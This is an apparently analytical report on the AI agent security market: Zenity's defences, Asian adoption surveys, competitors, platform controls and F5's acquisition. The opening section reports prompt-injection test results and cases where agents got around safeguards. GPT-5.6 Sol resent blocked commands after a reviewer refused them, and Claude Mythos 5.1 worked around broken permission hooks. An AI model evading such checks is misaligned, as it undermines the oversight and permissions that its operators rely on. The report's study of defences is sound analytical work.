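The best results in Anthropic's card came from combining defences. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in a test with ten attempts in each of 110 browser scenarios. None succeeded with "auto mode", which adds the probes and a second filter that blocks dangerous tool calls. Auto mode also stopped every attack on Opus 5, which had failed in seven scenarios without it. The test doesn't separate the effect of the tool-call filter from that of the probes. The attacks were also developed against an older model, so attacks designed to beat auto mode might have done better.

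Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers, because one inspects what comes in and the other what goes out. If a model lets through 1% of attacks and a check misses 5% of those, only 0.05% succeed. This calculation holds only if the layers fail independently. Two language models that read the same misleading ticket may well make the same mistake, whereas a read-only login fails for entirely different reasons. In Anthropic's tests on screen control, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.07% of the time with or without the probes.

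Adding a simple instruction can also help. *LITMUS* (2026) tested one that told agents to consider the risks of an action before taking it and to refuse if it looked unsafe. Harmful outward messages fell to zero for both models tested, but the paper concludes that somebody must still verify what happens on the computer.

An agent may also try to get around a check. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands. In a test that began just after this reviewer had blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by sending a similar command again, while Astra never tried. Anthropic monitored its own staff's AI use and found rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, worked around broken permission hooks. Zenity uses this kind of connection on programmers' computers. Such workarounds and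 similar problems made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but they suggest that a broken hook should block the agent until someone repairs the hook.

Each layer takes computing power and time. OpenAI says monitoring all of Astra's tool use for customers has a "significant compute cost". In the tests on embodied agents, most guardrails slowed the agent, which took up to 2.2 times as long with the filters based on Llama Guard and EMBGuard as it did without a guardrail. Each layer can also add false alarms. Two independent checks that each wrongly block 0.1% of actions would interrupt about 10% of 50-step tasks, compared with about 5% for one check.

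A company can avoid much of this disruption by checking only the actions that matter. TechRepublic recommends human approval for payments, data exports, changes to access rights and destructive operations. If five of an agent's 50 steps move money or send data out, a check with a 0.1% false positive rate on only those steps would interrupt about 0.5% of tasks. The shop could let its agent look up orders and tracking records freely, use a fixed rule to block refunds that lack a tracking record, and save the slower check on intent for outgoing emails and large refunds.

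## How far Asian companies have adopted agents

Kliger told Gordon in August that putting the agent at the centre of security is "happening in Asia-Pacific faster than in previous waves", and named Japan, Korea, Singapore and Australia. He was comparing this wave of AI security with earlier ones, not Asia with the United States, and he gave no figures for any wave. Testing his claim would require figures for what Asian companies spent on prompt filters a few years ago and what they spend on agent security now. The available surveys instead measure how many companies use AI and how many have started with agents.

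A company is trying agents if it lets one department experiment with one, and running them if it relies on one every day to handle work such as refunds. Knowing whether a company is trying or running agents doesn't tell us how many it has, since one company may have three and another 100,000, most of them idle.

People in the industry often confuse the share of applications that include agents with the share of companies that run them. Norwest's *The Agent Is the New Perimeter* (2026), in which the lead investor explains why it backed Zenity, cites a Gartner prediction that 40% of enterprise applications will include agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. Mayagentic's *Entering the Agentic Era*, a vendor's blog post, also cites Gartner but says that under 5% of *enterprises* ran agents in 2025. This is probably the same figure, and if so, the change matters a lot, because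 a company with 200 applications could have agents in only eight of them, or 4%, and still count as a company that runs agents.

### Why Japanese surveys disagree

Zenity opens an article about its business in Japan with a Japanese Finance Ministry figure that 89% of large companies have adopted AI. The ministry's survey covered AI of any kind, and the top uses included drafting documents and collecting information, according to HRD's *AI use at Japanese companies surges*. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how widely companies have adopted agents.

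Other surveys produced much lower figures. The research firm Teikoku Databank found that about a third of companies used generative AI, according to Kyodo News' *Over 60% of Japanese firms with more than 1,000 workers use generative* (2026). Only 16% of companies in a Reuters survey had deployed AI company-wide, according to Allwork.Space's *Poll Finds Japan's AI Ambitions Outpace Corporate Adoption* (2026). The table adds two more detailed surveys, *DX動向2026* (2026) by IPA, a government technology agency, and *生成AIに関する実態調査2026 春 6カ国比較* (2026) by the consulting firm PwC Japan.

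| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Ministry, December to January | Companies of all sizes | Any AI in business operations | 75%, and 89% of large companies |
| PwC Japan, February 2026 | 932 managers at large organisations | Generative AI in use or being introduced | 87% |
| Teikoku Databank, March 2026 | 10,312 companies | Generative AI in use | 34.5%, and 63.6% of those with over 1,000 employees |
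| IPA, April to June 2026 | 1,799 companies | Any AI | 42.3% had introduced it, and 15.7% were trying it |
| Reuters, August 2026 | Japanese companies | Any AI | 16% company-wide, and about 60% in limited ways |

Much of the spread in adoption figures comes from differences in who was surveyed. PwC Japan questioned only managers who were involved in introducing generative AI, at organisations with revenue of at least 50 billion yen (roughly $300 million). Teikoku Databank's sample included companies with five employees or fewer. PwC Japan's sample is closer to Zenity's market, which is mainly very large companies, but managers who work on AI projects probably overstate how common such projects are.

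The industries Zenity targets are among those with higher adoption of generative AI. In PwC Japan's sample, 97% of respondents in telecommunications and 91% in finance said their organisation was using or introducing it. The figure was 87% in health care and 77% in energy and utilities, but those two groups had only 39 and 30 respondents.

IPA, which provides the most direct evidence on agents in ordinary Japanese companies, found that few companies used them in any department. The share of companies that had introduced generative AI rose from 22.6% to 44.0% in a year. But among companies that were using, trying or considering it, 63.3% said individual employees used it for their work, and only 11.9% had built it into a department's processes. When an employee asks a chatbot to summarise a meeting, a policy on confidential data is more important than a check on tool calls.

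### Japan and South Korea against the United States

PwC Japan put the same questions to managers in six countries, including 670 in the United States and 309 in South Korea. The table compares three of the answers.

| | Japan | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI in use or being introduced | 87% | 93% | 90% |
| Already offering customers a service that uses it | 27% | 35% | 56% |
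| Results far above expectations, among those using or introducing it | 10% | 12% | 42% |

Korean companies had adopted generative AI at least as widely as American ones, but they were less likely to have offered customers tools that use it and much less likely to be very pleased with it.

Japan was well behind the United States in adopting agents. About 33% of Japanese respondents had introduced agents or were doing so, compared with about 59% of American respondents. These averages are derived from PwC Japan's figures for the most satisfied respondents, among whom the rate was 72% in Japan, 39 percentage points above the national average, and 77% in the United States, 18 points above. The gap between the countries is far too large to be chance in samples of this size. PwC Japan also checked whether company size or industry could explain the national differences and found the same pattern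 within each group.

These figures combine companies that are still introducing agents with those already running them. The same subtraction on another question suggests that generative AI is a formal part of a department's work, or soon will be, for about 30% of Japanese respondents and 65% of American ones. Those percentages are closer to a measure of daily use, but they cover all generative AI, not just agents.

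The research firm IDC reported in December 2025 that 40% of American and 27% of Chinese enterprises had put agents into production (*Agent Adoption*, 2025). The American figure is compatible with PwC Japan's 59%, which also counts companies still introducing agents.

Other research firms are more cautious. According to Gartner figures quoted by Norwest, 17% of enterprises have deployed agents and more than 60% expect to within two years. The consulting firm McKinsey found that 23% of companies had scaled up agents while 39% were still running pilots, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that sells AI training and advice. TIMEWELL also cites a Gartner prediction that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, which means many companies now trying agents may never put them into regular use.

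In Singapore, 62.5% of larger companies used AI in 2024, up from 44% a year earlier, according to official statistics. Among small and medium-sized companies, the share rose from 4.2% to 14.5%. These figures cover AI of any kind, and most of the growth came before agents were widely available.

Kliger's claim of acceleration is plausible for Japan, where the share of companies using generative AI roughly doubled within a year. He also told Gordon that Asia was seeing an "explosion" of agent adoption "just like we're seeing in the U.S." That is an overstatement for Japan, where large companies were a little over half as likely as large American ones to have started adopting agents.

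### Where the billion agents came from

In Zenity's August announcement, Kliger said that "we enter the era of 1 billion agents", and Zenity wrote in a blog post about the round that this era "is here". Neither text gives a source for the figure.

The figure of one billion agents had been circulating for almost two years. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, set it as a goal at the company's 2024 conference, according to the newsletter The Weekly Swarm. In July 2025 Masayoshi Son, the founder of SoftBank, announced a plan for one billion agents within his group.

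The billion-agent figure most likely comes from an IDC forecast from December 2025, which projected that the number of active agents worldwide would exceed one billion by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. IDC repeated the figure in April in *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026). By June, Axios (2026) had used the forecast, including the 40-fold increase, to explain why Straiker, a rival of Zenity, had raised $64 million. Norwest writes more vaguely that "industry leaders are already talking about a billion agents in production".

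If IDC is the source, Zenity turned a forecast for 2029 into a description of 2026. Mayagentic quotes what appear to be newer IDC estimates for each year:

| Year | Active agents worldwide |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 28.6 million |
| 2026 | 68 million |
| 2027 | 162 million |
| 2028 | 386 million |
| 2029 | 919 million |
| 2030 | 2.2 billion |

On these estimates, the world had about 68 million agents when Zenity announced its round and will reach a billion in 2030. The estimates are based on growth of about 138% a year. If the number only doubled each year from 2026, there would be 544 million agents in 2029.

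It is also unclear how much each agent in IDC's count does. The count includes agents that come inside rented software as well as those that companies build themselves. IDC expects a billion agents to carry out 217 billion actions a day and use 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls". That is 217 actions per agent, but only about 17 tokens or calls per action. The shop's ticket agent would use more than 17 tokens just to read a short complaint, so unless the unit mostly means calls, IDC must expect many of these actions to be trivial.

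### SoftBank's 2.5 million agents

SoftBank Corp., the telecoms business that uses Zenity's software, gave all its employees access to generative AI tools in June 2025 and asked each of them to create 100 agents over the summer. By the end of August they had made more than 2.5 million, according to SoftBank (2025).

The company ran seminars and online courses, and staff shared their agents on internal messaging tools. The aim was to get people used to AI. In a follow-up survey with 9,207 responses, nearly 90% of respondents said they understood generative AI better, and about 80% could picture using it in their future work. SoftBank doesn't say how many of the agents are still used or how many can do more than produce text. One employee commented, "Next, I want to focus on creating higher-quality agents", which suggests that some of the first hundred weren't very good.

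Companies can create far more agents than they run. If all 2.5 million had been active, one Japanese company would have had nearly a tenth of the world's agents, by IDC's estimate, after a single summer. Most were probably exercises that their makers soon forgot.

Forgotten agents can still be a security risk if they stay connected to a mailbox or a customer database. A company in SoftBank's position therefore has a use for software that lists agents and finds their owners, even if only a few of the agents do any work. It has less use for software that checks each action, because idle agents don't take any.

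Son's target was 400 times larger. He wanted a billion agents in use by the end of 2025 and estimated that replacing one employee would take about 1,000 of them, according to heise online's *Softbank*. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Softbank developing autonomous AI agents* (2025) reports that he put the cost at 40 yen per agent per month, or about $3.2 billion a year in total, but gave few details of how SoftBank would build the agents. In its account from that December, SoftBank Corp. celebrates the 2.5 million and does not mention the billion. The target covered the whole group, while the 2.5 million covered only one company in it, but there is little sign that the group came close.

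### Hitachi's factory agent and LG's office assistant

Hitachi's industrial agents are closer to daily work, but those it has described in most detail mainly advise people. In April 2025, Hitachi and the air-conditioner maker Daikin began a trial of an agent that diagnoses equipment failures at a Daikin factory. The agent uses plant drawings and maintenance records to suggest a likely cause and a repair, and a maintenance worker decides what to do.

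LG opened ChatEXAONE, an assistant built on the group's own language models, to its employees in late 2024. They use it to search and summarise documents and to write code. In August 2025 LG CNS, the group's IT services company, launched AgenticWorks, a platform on which other companies can build agents. Customers worried about securing their agents might want a product like Zenity's, but the launch alone doesn't show that many customers run agents on the platform.

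### What governments ask of companies that use agents

Singapore has the most specific guidance. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access before switching it on, make named people responsible for it, and decide which actions need a person's approval. It also advises them to test the agent before use, monitor it afterwards, and teach users what it can and can't do. This advice matches what Zenity sells more closely than the other Asian texts do, but it is voluntary, and a company could follow it with its own logs and approval steps.

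South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is binding. Most of its duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so a company that uses an agent only for its own paperwork has few obligations. If the online shop were Korean, it would have to tell customers that its ticket agent was AI. A bank whose agent assessed loan applications would also have to manage risks, provide human oversight and keep records, because the act classes loan screening as "high-impact" AI. The maximum fine of 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, is unlikely to persuade a large bank to buy security software, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

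Japan's 2025 AI law is mainly meant to promote the technology. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the law sets no fines. The government also advises businesses, in separate voluntary AI guidelines, to use an AI system only within the range its provider intended.

None of these texts requires an ordinary company to check each of an agent's actions before it happens. Privacy law probably gives companies a stronger incentive to check. In all three countries, a company may be held responsible if its agent sends one customer's address to another customer, just as it may be if a clerk does.

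### Whether companies also want agent security

The evidence of demand in Asia is good for generative AI, fair for agents and thin for agent security. The best sign of interest in security is an IPA survey that asked Japanese companies where they hoped the public and private sectors would invest in AI. Information security came first, with 58.4%, while 33.5% chose agents. However, companies that hope for investment in security may not buy a security product themselves.

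Few companies had done much to manage AI's risks. IPA found that 14.2% of companies using, trying or considering AI had risk management specifically for it. In PwC Japan's survey, about 15% of Japanese respondents and 20% of American ones thought their company's AI governance and risk controls worked well enough, by the same subtraction as before. These figures could show an unmet need, as a seller of security software would say. They could equally mean that most companies don't yet see enough danger to spend money on, which would make sense if their employees mainly use AI to summarise documents.

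That may change as companies do more with AI. Among Japanese respondents whose results far exceeded expectations, 69% wanted governance in place before AI use expanded, compared with 41% of those whose results disappointed. The first group had only 83 people, but they were the most likely to be using agents.

If insurers began to require controls on AI agents, companies would have a financial reason to buy them, which the three governments have not provided. MS&AD, a large Japanese insurance group, sells a policy that covers leaks, copyright infringement and false output from generative AI. One of its managers told PwC Japan that, when deciding whether to cover a customer, the insurer would need to consider the customer's controls against three kinds of failure: an AI system that isn't good enough for the job, one that doesn't do what its user intended, and one that somebody misuses.

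Before investing in Zenity, Norwest consulted security chiefs from its own network. Norwest says they described agent security as spending they could not put off, and that most of the potential customers among them asked to meet Zenity. It doesn't say whether any of the security chiefs worked in Asia.

Zenity's business in Japan looks new. In its *Country Manager* advertisement, Zenity seeks someone in Tokyo to lead all its sales in Japan and, for now, to sell the product personally as well. Kliger told Gordon that in Asia "the market is basically coming to us", and a few large customers may well have approached Zenity before it had much of a sales team there.

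## Rival start-ups and the controls that platform owners build in

A company that wants to control its agents can buy software from Zenity, from one of many other start-ups, from a large security firm, or from the owner of the platform the agents run on. These products overlap, but some control the agent's actions, while others control the data it can reach, its identity and permissions, or network traffic.

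### Four places for a control

Onyx Security, another Israeli start-up, is probably the closest to Zenity. Its software sits between a company's agents and the systems they use, follows each step of an agent's reasoning and inspects every action before it takes effect, according to *Onyx raises $113M to keep humans in control of AI agents* (Dina, 2026). A control in this position can compare a request with the action it leads to. If the shop's ticket agent is about to email one customer's address to another customer, the software could detect that the recipient doesn't match the order. The other kinds of control would probably let the email through, because the agent is allowed to read addresses, its login is valid and the mail server is an approved destination.

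Sentra applies its controls to the data. It classifies a company's stored data and maps which people, service accounts and agents can reach each dataset (Riley, 2026, *Sentra raises $150M to control what AI agents can reach*). If somebody at the shop exported the full customer list two years ago and left it in a folder that the ticket agent can open, Onyx has no action to inspect until the agent opens the file. Sentra could find the file, recognise its contents and remove it or cut off the agent's access. It also analyses the data inside the customer's own environment, whereas Zenity's check in Copilot Studio requires a company to send out its agents' conversations.

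Oasis Security works on identity and permissions. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cyera raises $400M more amid AI agent security push* that the company maps the accounts agents use to log in, identifies which agents use each one and flags access that is too broad. The shop might learn from this map that its ticket agent shares a login with a forgotten reporting agent. Checking the ticket agent's actions would not reveal the other agent. But the map can't show whether a particular refund made through a valid login was justified.

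Zscaler controls network traffic. Its software checks whether a user or program may connect to a particular resource, wherever the connection comes from (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*). It could detect an engineer's unregistered script calling a language model, which Zenity might miss, provided the script's traffic passes through Zscaler. It would have more trouble with an agent that reads and changes records inside a single rented online service, because those steps may never cross the company's network.

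These firms' products are already starting to overlap. Cyera began by helping companies find their sensitive data, then launched a product that can block an agent's risky actions or quarantine the whole agent. In September it completed its $1 billion purchase of Oasis, Deutscher reports. Zenity checks agents' permissions as well as their actions.

### The money behind Zenity's rivals

Zenity and five competitors raised a total of $913 million between July and November 2026.

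| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Main control | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo Security | 20 July | $100 million | Not known | Settings and policies for software with agent features | Agent security |
| Onyx | 30 July | $113 million | About $640 million | Agents' actions | Agent security |
| Zenity | 3 August | $125 million | $500 million, as reported | Agents' actions and settings | Agent security |
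| Cyera | 22 September | $400 million | Over $12 billion | Data, with identity added through Oasis | Data security |
| Rein | 8 October | $25 million | Not known | Agents' actions | Agent security and defence against hackers' agents |
| Sentra | 4 November | $150 million | Undisclosed | Data | Data security |

Cyera and Sentra raised about 60% of the $913 million total. Both would have a business without agents, so the total overstates how much investors put into agent security. The four more specialised companies raised $363 million, nearly all of it in the two weeks between Neo's announcement and Zenity's.

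Neo is broader than Zenity in one respect. It aims to cover ordinary business programs that gain agent features through an update, as well as products bought as agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Neo Security bags $100M to build the secure control layer* (2026). Rein runs a small program, called a sidecar, alongside an agent to analyse its prompts, database access and calls to other programs, and to learn what is normal for that agent, according to Wheatley's *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents* (2026). This should give Rein a close view of agents that a company builds itself. The sidecar would presumably be harder to use with rented agents, because the customer doesn't control the computers they run on.

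Investors valued Onyx more highly than Zenity, even though Onyx had launched publicly only four months earlier. Onyx says it secures more than 1.1 million agents across its customers. SoftBank Corp.'s employees made more than twice as many in one summer, mostly for practice, so the count doesn't show how large Onyx's business is. Without revenue figures for Onyx, it is hard to tell whether Onyx was overvalued or Zenity undervalued.

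The venture firm Bessemer invested in three of the six companies, leading Onyx's round, co-leading Neo's and joining Sentra's. Bessemer may expect companies to buy several kinds of control, or it may not know which kind will win. Either way, its investments are weak evidence for Zenity's view that guarding actions matters most.

### What Microsoft and Amazon include

Platform owners may be a greater threat to Zenity than these start-ups. They already have the customers, and they can build controls into the software that runs the agents.

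On 1 May 2026, Microsoft began general sales of Agent 365, a service for managing agents (Microsoft, 2026). Its registry lists agents built with Microsoft's tools, agents from partner companies and others that customers register themselves. Microsoft also gives agents their own identities in its Entra directory, which helps companies tell an agent's activity from a person's, a common problem in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey. A company can use an agent's identity to revoke its access. On employees' devices, Microsoft's newer controls can restrict an agent without locking out the employee.

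Agent 365's network controls can also limit Copilot Studio agents, and agents on employees' devices, to approved websites. Microsoft says security teams can block an agent's actions when there are signs of a compromise, an unusual sign-in or risky handling of data.

In November Microsoft extended the service further into Zenity's market. Agents on platforms from Salesforce, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies can now get Entra identities, according to Microsoft (2026), and the rollout is due to finish in December. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) says that Defender, the company's security product, can also assess the settings of agents built on Amazon's, Google's and Anthropic's platforms. Both features were still in preview, and Microsoft warned that what customers can do with connected agents varies by platform.

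Microsoft says companies had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 by then. That is nearly three quarters of the 68 million active agents that IDC apparently estimated for the whole world in 2026. IDC's estimate may be far too low, and many of the registered agents are probably idle. Microsoft's figure still shows how quickly a platform owner can fill a registry. Zenity, by contrast, has to win customers one at a time, and each customer must then connect its platforms to Zenity.

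Amazon's own catalogue, AWS Agent Registry, is part of Bedrock AgentCore. It lists agents and tools and includes approval steps and a log for auditors, according to AiSeek's *AWS Agent Registry launches in GovCloud US‑West* (2026). On 6 November Amazon made it generally available in one of its cloud regions for US public-sector customers. Customers can use the registry and the Cedar rules that Amazon enforces outside an agent's code to list agents and restrict what they do, without buying a separate product.

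Amazon's plans go beyond a catalogue. Kelly (2026) reports in *Trust and security top of mind* that governance and security were a main theme when Matt Garman, the head of AWS, presented its agent strategy on 1 December. Hinchcliffe (2026) concludes in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight* that AWS "wants to govern the work, not just supply the compute".

### Whether a company still needs an independent product

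The usual argument for an independent product is that companies run agents on several platforms. Zenity calls coverage of rented agents, custom-built agents and agents on devices "a structural requirement for governance, not a premium feature". Without such a product, a bank that uses Copilot Studio, Agentforce and Bedrock would have to check all three to find out which agents can reach its customer records.

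Microsoft now makes almost the same argument for its own product. It describes a company whose sales team builds agents in Agentforce, whose data team uses Databricks and whose developers use Amazon's Bedrock, each with a separate console and record of agents. So Zenity can no longer rely on offering a single list of a company's agents. But on Amazon's platform Microsoft, like Zenity, depends on the access Amazon allows.

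Independence also matters when a platform's owner has to judge its own agents. When Zenity reported attacks on AI products, some vendors fixed the flaws and others declined. An owner that considers a behaviour normal may not design its security product to flag it. A bank might reasonably want another company to look for such behaviour, as it hires outside auditors to check its accounts.

Platform owners sometimes acknowledge serious problems in their own agents. Microsoft rated Zenity's Copilot Studio finding critical and paid a reward for it. Zenity also has conflicts of interest. It sells more when platforms look unsafe, but it needs the owners' cooperation to connect to those platforms, and Microsoft's venture fund has invested in it.

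Platform owners control the interfaces, an advantage that is hard to overcome. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft decides what an outside checker receives, how long it has to answer and whether it can do anything besides allow or block. Microsoft also changed how other software registers agents when it introduced Agent 365. Agents registered through the older interface would have to be registered again through a new one, according to Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365*. The change looks like routine maintenance rather than an attack on competitors, but an independent company has to keep up with such changes on every platform it supports.

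The other advantage is bundling. Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month on its own, but it is also included in Microsoft 365 E7, a larger package of office and security software. A bank with 20,000 employees who use agents would pay $3.6 million a year at the separate price. If it already had E7, it would pay nothing extra for Agent 365, and its security chief would have to justify paying Zenity as well.

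A company that runs nearly all its agents on one platform should probably try the platform owner's controls first. The case for Zenity is stronger when a company uses several platforms, but it increasingly rests on checking agents' actions, because Microsoft now offers lists and risk assessments for other companies' agents too. Zenity also needs the platform owners' help most when checking actions.

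### What Gartner's rating measures

Gartner named Zenity the company to beat in its report on AI agent governance, published on 17 April 2026. In the passage that Zenity quoted, Gartner cited the company's "purpose-built agentic-centric architecture, intent-aware detection and continued end-user interest". Gartner also praised Zenity for covering agents in subscription software, in the cloud and on devices.

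The report considered technical capabilities, customer implementations, the potential customer base, the business model, key partnerships and the wider ecosystem, according to Claw Times. Most of these concern Zenity's prospects as a business. They matter to buyers, who want a supplier that will still exist in three years, but they don't replace testing the software.

Gartner counted Zenity's research as a commercial strength, writing that the company's contributions to industry security standards help it by "creating the market demand which they can address with their offering". Buyers therefore have reason to read Zenity's research with some care.

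In June Gartner also named Palo Alto Networks, a large American security company, the company to beat in the neighbouring category of AI security platforms, for the second year in a row. Gartner's reasons include the company's acquisitions and its "large installed base and distribution channels" (Palo Alto Networks, 2026). Palo Alto's product also finds agents and controls them as they work, so Zenity could lead its own category and still lose customers to a company that leads a broader one.

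Both companies reproduce Gartner's disclaimer that its publications are opinions, not statements of fact, and that it endorses no product. The rating is decent evidence that informed analysts took Zenity seriously in April, but it came before Microsoft started general sales of Agent 365, and the market has changed a great deal since.

### Why large security firms are buying

On 3 November CrowdStrike, best known for software that protects computers and other devices, announced that it would buy two AI security start-ups, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode. It did not disclose the terms. The Wall Street Journal put the prices at about $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode, according to *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026).

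Fiddler's software tests agents before a company launches them, then filters malicious prompts and harmful output once they are running. It also helps developers find the step in an agent's reasoning that went wrong. Dreadnode looks for weaknesses in agents by simulating attacks with more than 100 techniques, according to Deutscher (2026) in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*.

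CrowdStrike also introduced an "AI Kill Switch" that lets an administrator shut down an agent, cut off its network access and stop it from restarting. Because a person has to use the switch, it would come too late to stop a ticket agent from deleting last month's orders with one command. It would be more useful against an attack like the Hugging Face break-in, which lasted days.

Twenty days later, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares, nearly 90 times the reported price of Fiddler and Dreadnode combined. CrowdStrike's software monitors what an agent does on a device, while Zscaler's sets rules for what the agent can reach over the network. CrowdStrike plans to combine records from both, so an investigator could see that an agent opened a customer file and where it connected next.

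CrowdStrike and Zscaler had already tried to achieve much of this as partners. Kerravala (2026) writes in *CrowdStrike's Zscaler deal is a $44B vote for platformization* that they had more than 2,000 customers in common and had connected their products in 16 ways. Jay Chaudhry, Zscaler's chief executive, told analysts that "when you integrate as partners, there's only so much you can do". Kerravala agrees and argues that attackers exploit the gaps between separate products. Chaudhry was defending a deal he had just signed, but his point is serious for Zenity, whose product consists largely of connections to other companies' software.

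Sales are another motive. Otto reports that CrowdStrike hopes to reach about 8,000 Zscaler customers that don't yet buy from it. Sales also motivate small acquisitions. A start-up may need years to win a few hundred large customers, but a big security firm can offer the start-up's product to thousands of existing customers when their contracts come up for renewal.

Large firms could build these products themselves, and sometimes do. CrowdStrike already had its own, narrower check for Copilot Studio. Fiddler brings software that analyses an agent's reasoning, which CrowdStrike would otherwise have to develop from scratch while its competitors sold theirs. CrowdStrike also gets people with rare skills. Alspach reports that Dreadnode's team will join its AI research lab.

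Palo Alto Networks has done much the same through several acquisitions. Portkey provides a gateway for agents' traffic, Koi covers agents on devices, and CyberArk manages their identities and access. Palo Alto Networks acknowledges that combining acquired products can leave customers with fragmented tools, a problem Gartner had raised, and says it has put the controls into a single management system. CrowdStrike expects to complete its largest acquisition, Zscaler, between August 2027 and January 2028, so its customers will have to wait longer to see how well the two companies' products work together.

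## The agreed sale to F5

F5 agreed to buy Zenity ten days after CrowdStrike announced its purchase of Zscaler. F5, based in Seattle, sells equipment and software that companies place in front of their applications to spread requests across servers and filter out attacks. It is much larger than Zenity, with revenue of $865 million in the quarter that ended in June 2026, up 11% from a year earlier.

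On 3 December F5 signed an agreement to buy all of Zenity's shares for about $700 million, according to InsiderPost's *F5 to acquire Zenity for $700 million* (2026), which summarises F5's securities filings. F5 will also give Zenity's employees equity to persuade them to stay. It plans to pay for the shares with its own cash and an unsecured loan of up to $500 million. If F5 borrows the full amount, it will need about $200 million of its own cash, which is less than its adjusted profit for the June quarter.

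The agreement doesn't depend on the loan, so F5 would have to find the money elsewhere if its lenders backed out. F5 expects to complete the purchase between January and March 2027 if regulators approve it. Nothing suggests that the terms have changed since the announcement.

### Why the press gave three prices

On 30 November, Calcalist reported that F5 and Zenity were discussing a price of about $1 billion in cash and stock (Faisal, 2026, *F5 in Talks to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity*). After the announcement, Globes reported a price of $900 million, with $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock. The Jerusalem Post also reported roughly $900 million.

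F5's own figure of $700 million is the most reliable, because a listed company can face legal action if it misstates a price in a securities filing. But the higher figures may include payments that F5 leaves out.

F5's $700 million price is "cash-free and debt-free", which means it covers only the business. At closing, a buyer normally adds the company's cash to the price and subtracts its debts. If Zenity had $100 million in cash and no debt, F5 would pay the shareholders $800 million but receive the $100 million along with the company. The $700 million also excludes the retention equity for employees.

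Zenity received about $115 million of new capital in August and probably still has most of it. A company with about 250 employees might spend $5 million a month on them, and customers' payments would cover part of that. The table shows two possible ways to reconcile the figures.

| Part of the package | If Globes has the total right | If Zenity has $100 million in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the business | $700 million | $700 million |
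| Zenity's cash, after debts | $50 million | $100 million |
| Equity to retain staff | $150 million | $150 million |
| Total | $900 million | $950 million |

Only the first row comes from F5. The rest is inferred, because F5 has not disclosed the value of the retention equity and Zenity has not published its cash balance. Both columns assume that the $150 million in stock reported by Globes is the retention equity. A cash balance of $50 million looks low so soon after the August round, though debts and the costs of the sale could reduce the payment. The second column's total is close to Calcalist's $1 billion, so all three reports may describe roughly the same deal. Alternatively, the price may have fallen during the talks, or somebody may have given reporters an inflated figure.

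Some details in Globes don't fit this explanation. It reports that investors as well as employees will receive F5 shares, whereas retention equity should go only to employees. It also reports that each founder owns 10% of Zenity and will receive about $100 million in cash, but 10% of $750 million is $75 million.

### What Zenity's shareholders gain

At $700 million, F5 is paying 1.4 times the $500 million at which investors reportedly valued Zenity in August; at $900 million, it would be paying 1.8 times. But retention equity pays employees for staying, so it isn't profit for investors. The table shows the ratio for several possible payments to shareholders, both if the August valuation included the new money and if it didn't.

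| Paid for Zenity's shares | If $500 million was post-money | If $500 million was pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| $700 million, with nothing added for cash | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| $750 million, the cash part in Globes | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| $800 million, with $100 million added for cash | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| $900 million, if all of it went to shareholders | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The third row is probably the best guide to the August investors' return. The August valuation included Zenity's cash, so a fair comparison adds that cash to F5's price too. If the valuation was post-money, an investor who put in $10 million in August would get back about $16 million within eight months. That is a quick profit, but venture funds usually hope for several times their money from a success, because many of their other investments fail.

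The earliest investors did much better. Globes estimates that Vertex will receive 20 to 30 times what it invested in the seed round, which valued Zenity at $15 million. F5's price is about 47 times that valuation, but each later round created new shares and reduced earlier investors' stakes. If the three later rounds each cut Vertex's seed stake by a fifth, about half of it would remain, and Vertex would get about 24 times its money, which is within Globes' range.

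Based on the shareholdings Globes reported, a $700 million price would give Vertex about $105 million for its 15%, Intel Capital $84 million to $91 million, each founder $70 million, and UpWest $35 million to $42 million. The investors' right to get their money back first probably won't affect these amounts, because F5 is paying more per share than investors paid in any round. On ordinary terms, they would receive more by taking their share of the whole price than by taking their money back.

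F5 is buying every share, so SoftBank, Hitachi and LG will lose their stakes only months after buying them. If their funds invested partly to gain influence over a supplier, they will need ordinary contracts with F5 to keep any of that influence. Microsoft's fund M12 will also have to sell whatever it still holds.

### What F5 expects to earn, and what it gives up

F5 expects $20 million in revenue from Zenity in fiscal 2027, equivalent to about $27 million to $40 million for a full year. F5 is therefore paying roughly 17 to 26 times annual revenue.

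F5 was worth about $17 billion in the summer of 2025, according to Ynetnews' *Hot AI summer*. Its revenue was then $780 million a quarter, so investors valued it at between five and six times annual revenue. F5 is paying a much higher multiple of Zenity's revenue, which makes sense only if Zenity keeps growing fast or helps F5 sell its other products.

According to KBY Technologies' *F5 Zenity Acquisition*, F5 expects Zenity to add at least one percentage point to its revenue growth in each of fiscal 2028 and 2029. At F5's current size, a percentage point is about $35 million a year. Added to the $20 million for 2027, that would bring Zenity's revenue to about $55 million in 2028 and $90 million in 2029. The price would then look less steep, at about eight times revenue.

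Zenity could meet F5's 2028 forecast without continuing to triple its revenue. To reach $55 million, it would need to grow to between 1.4 and 2.1 times the full-year revenue implied for 2027. F5 forecast "at least" that amount, so it may hope for more.

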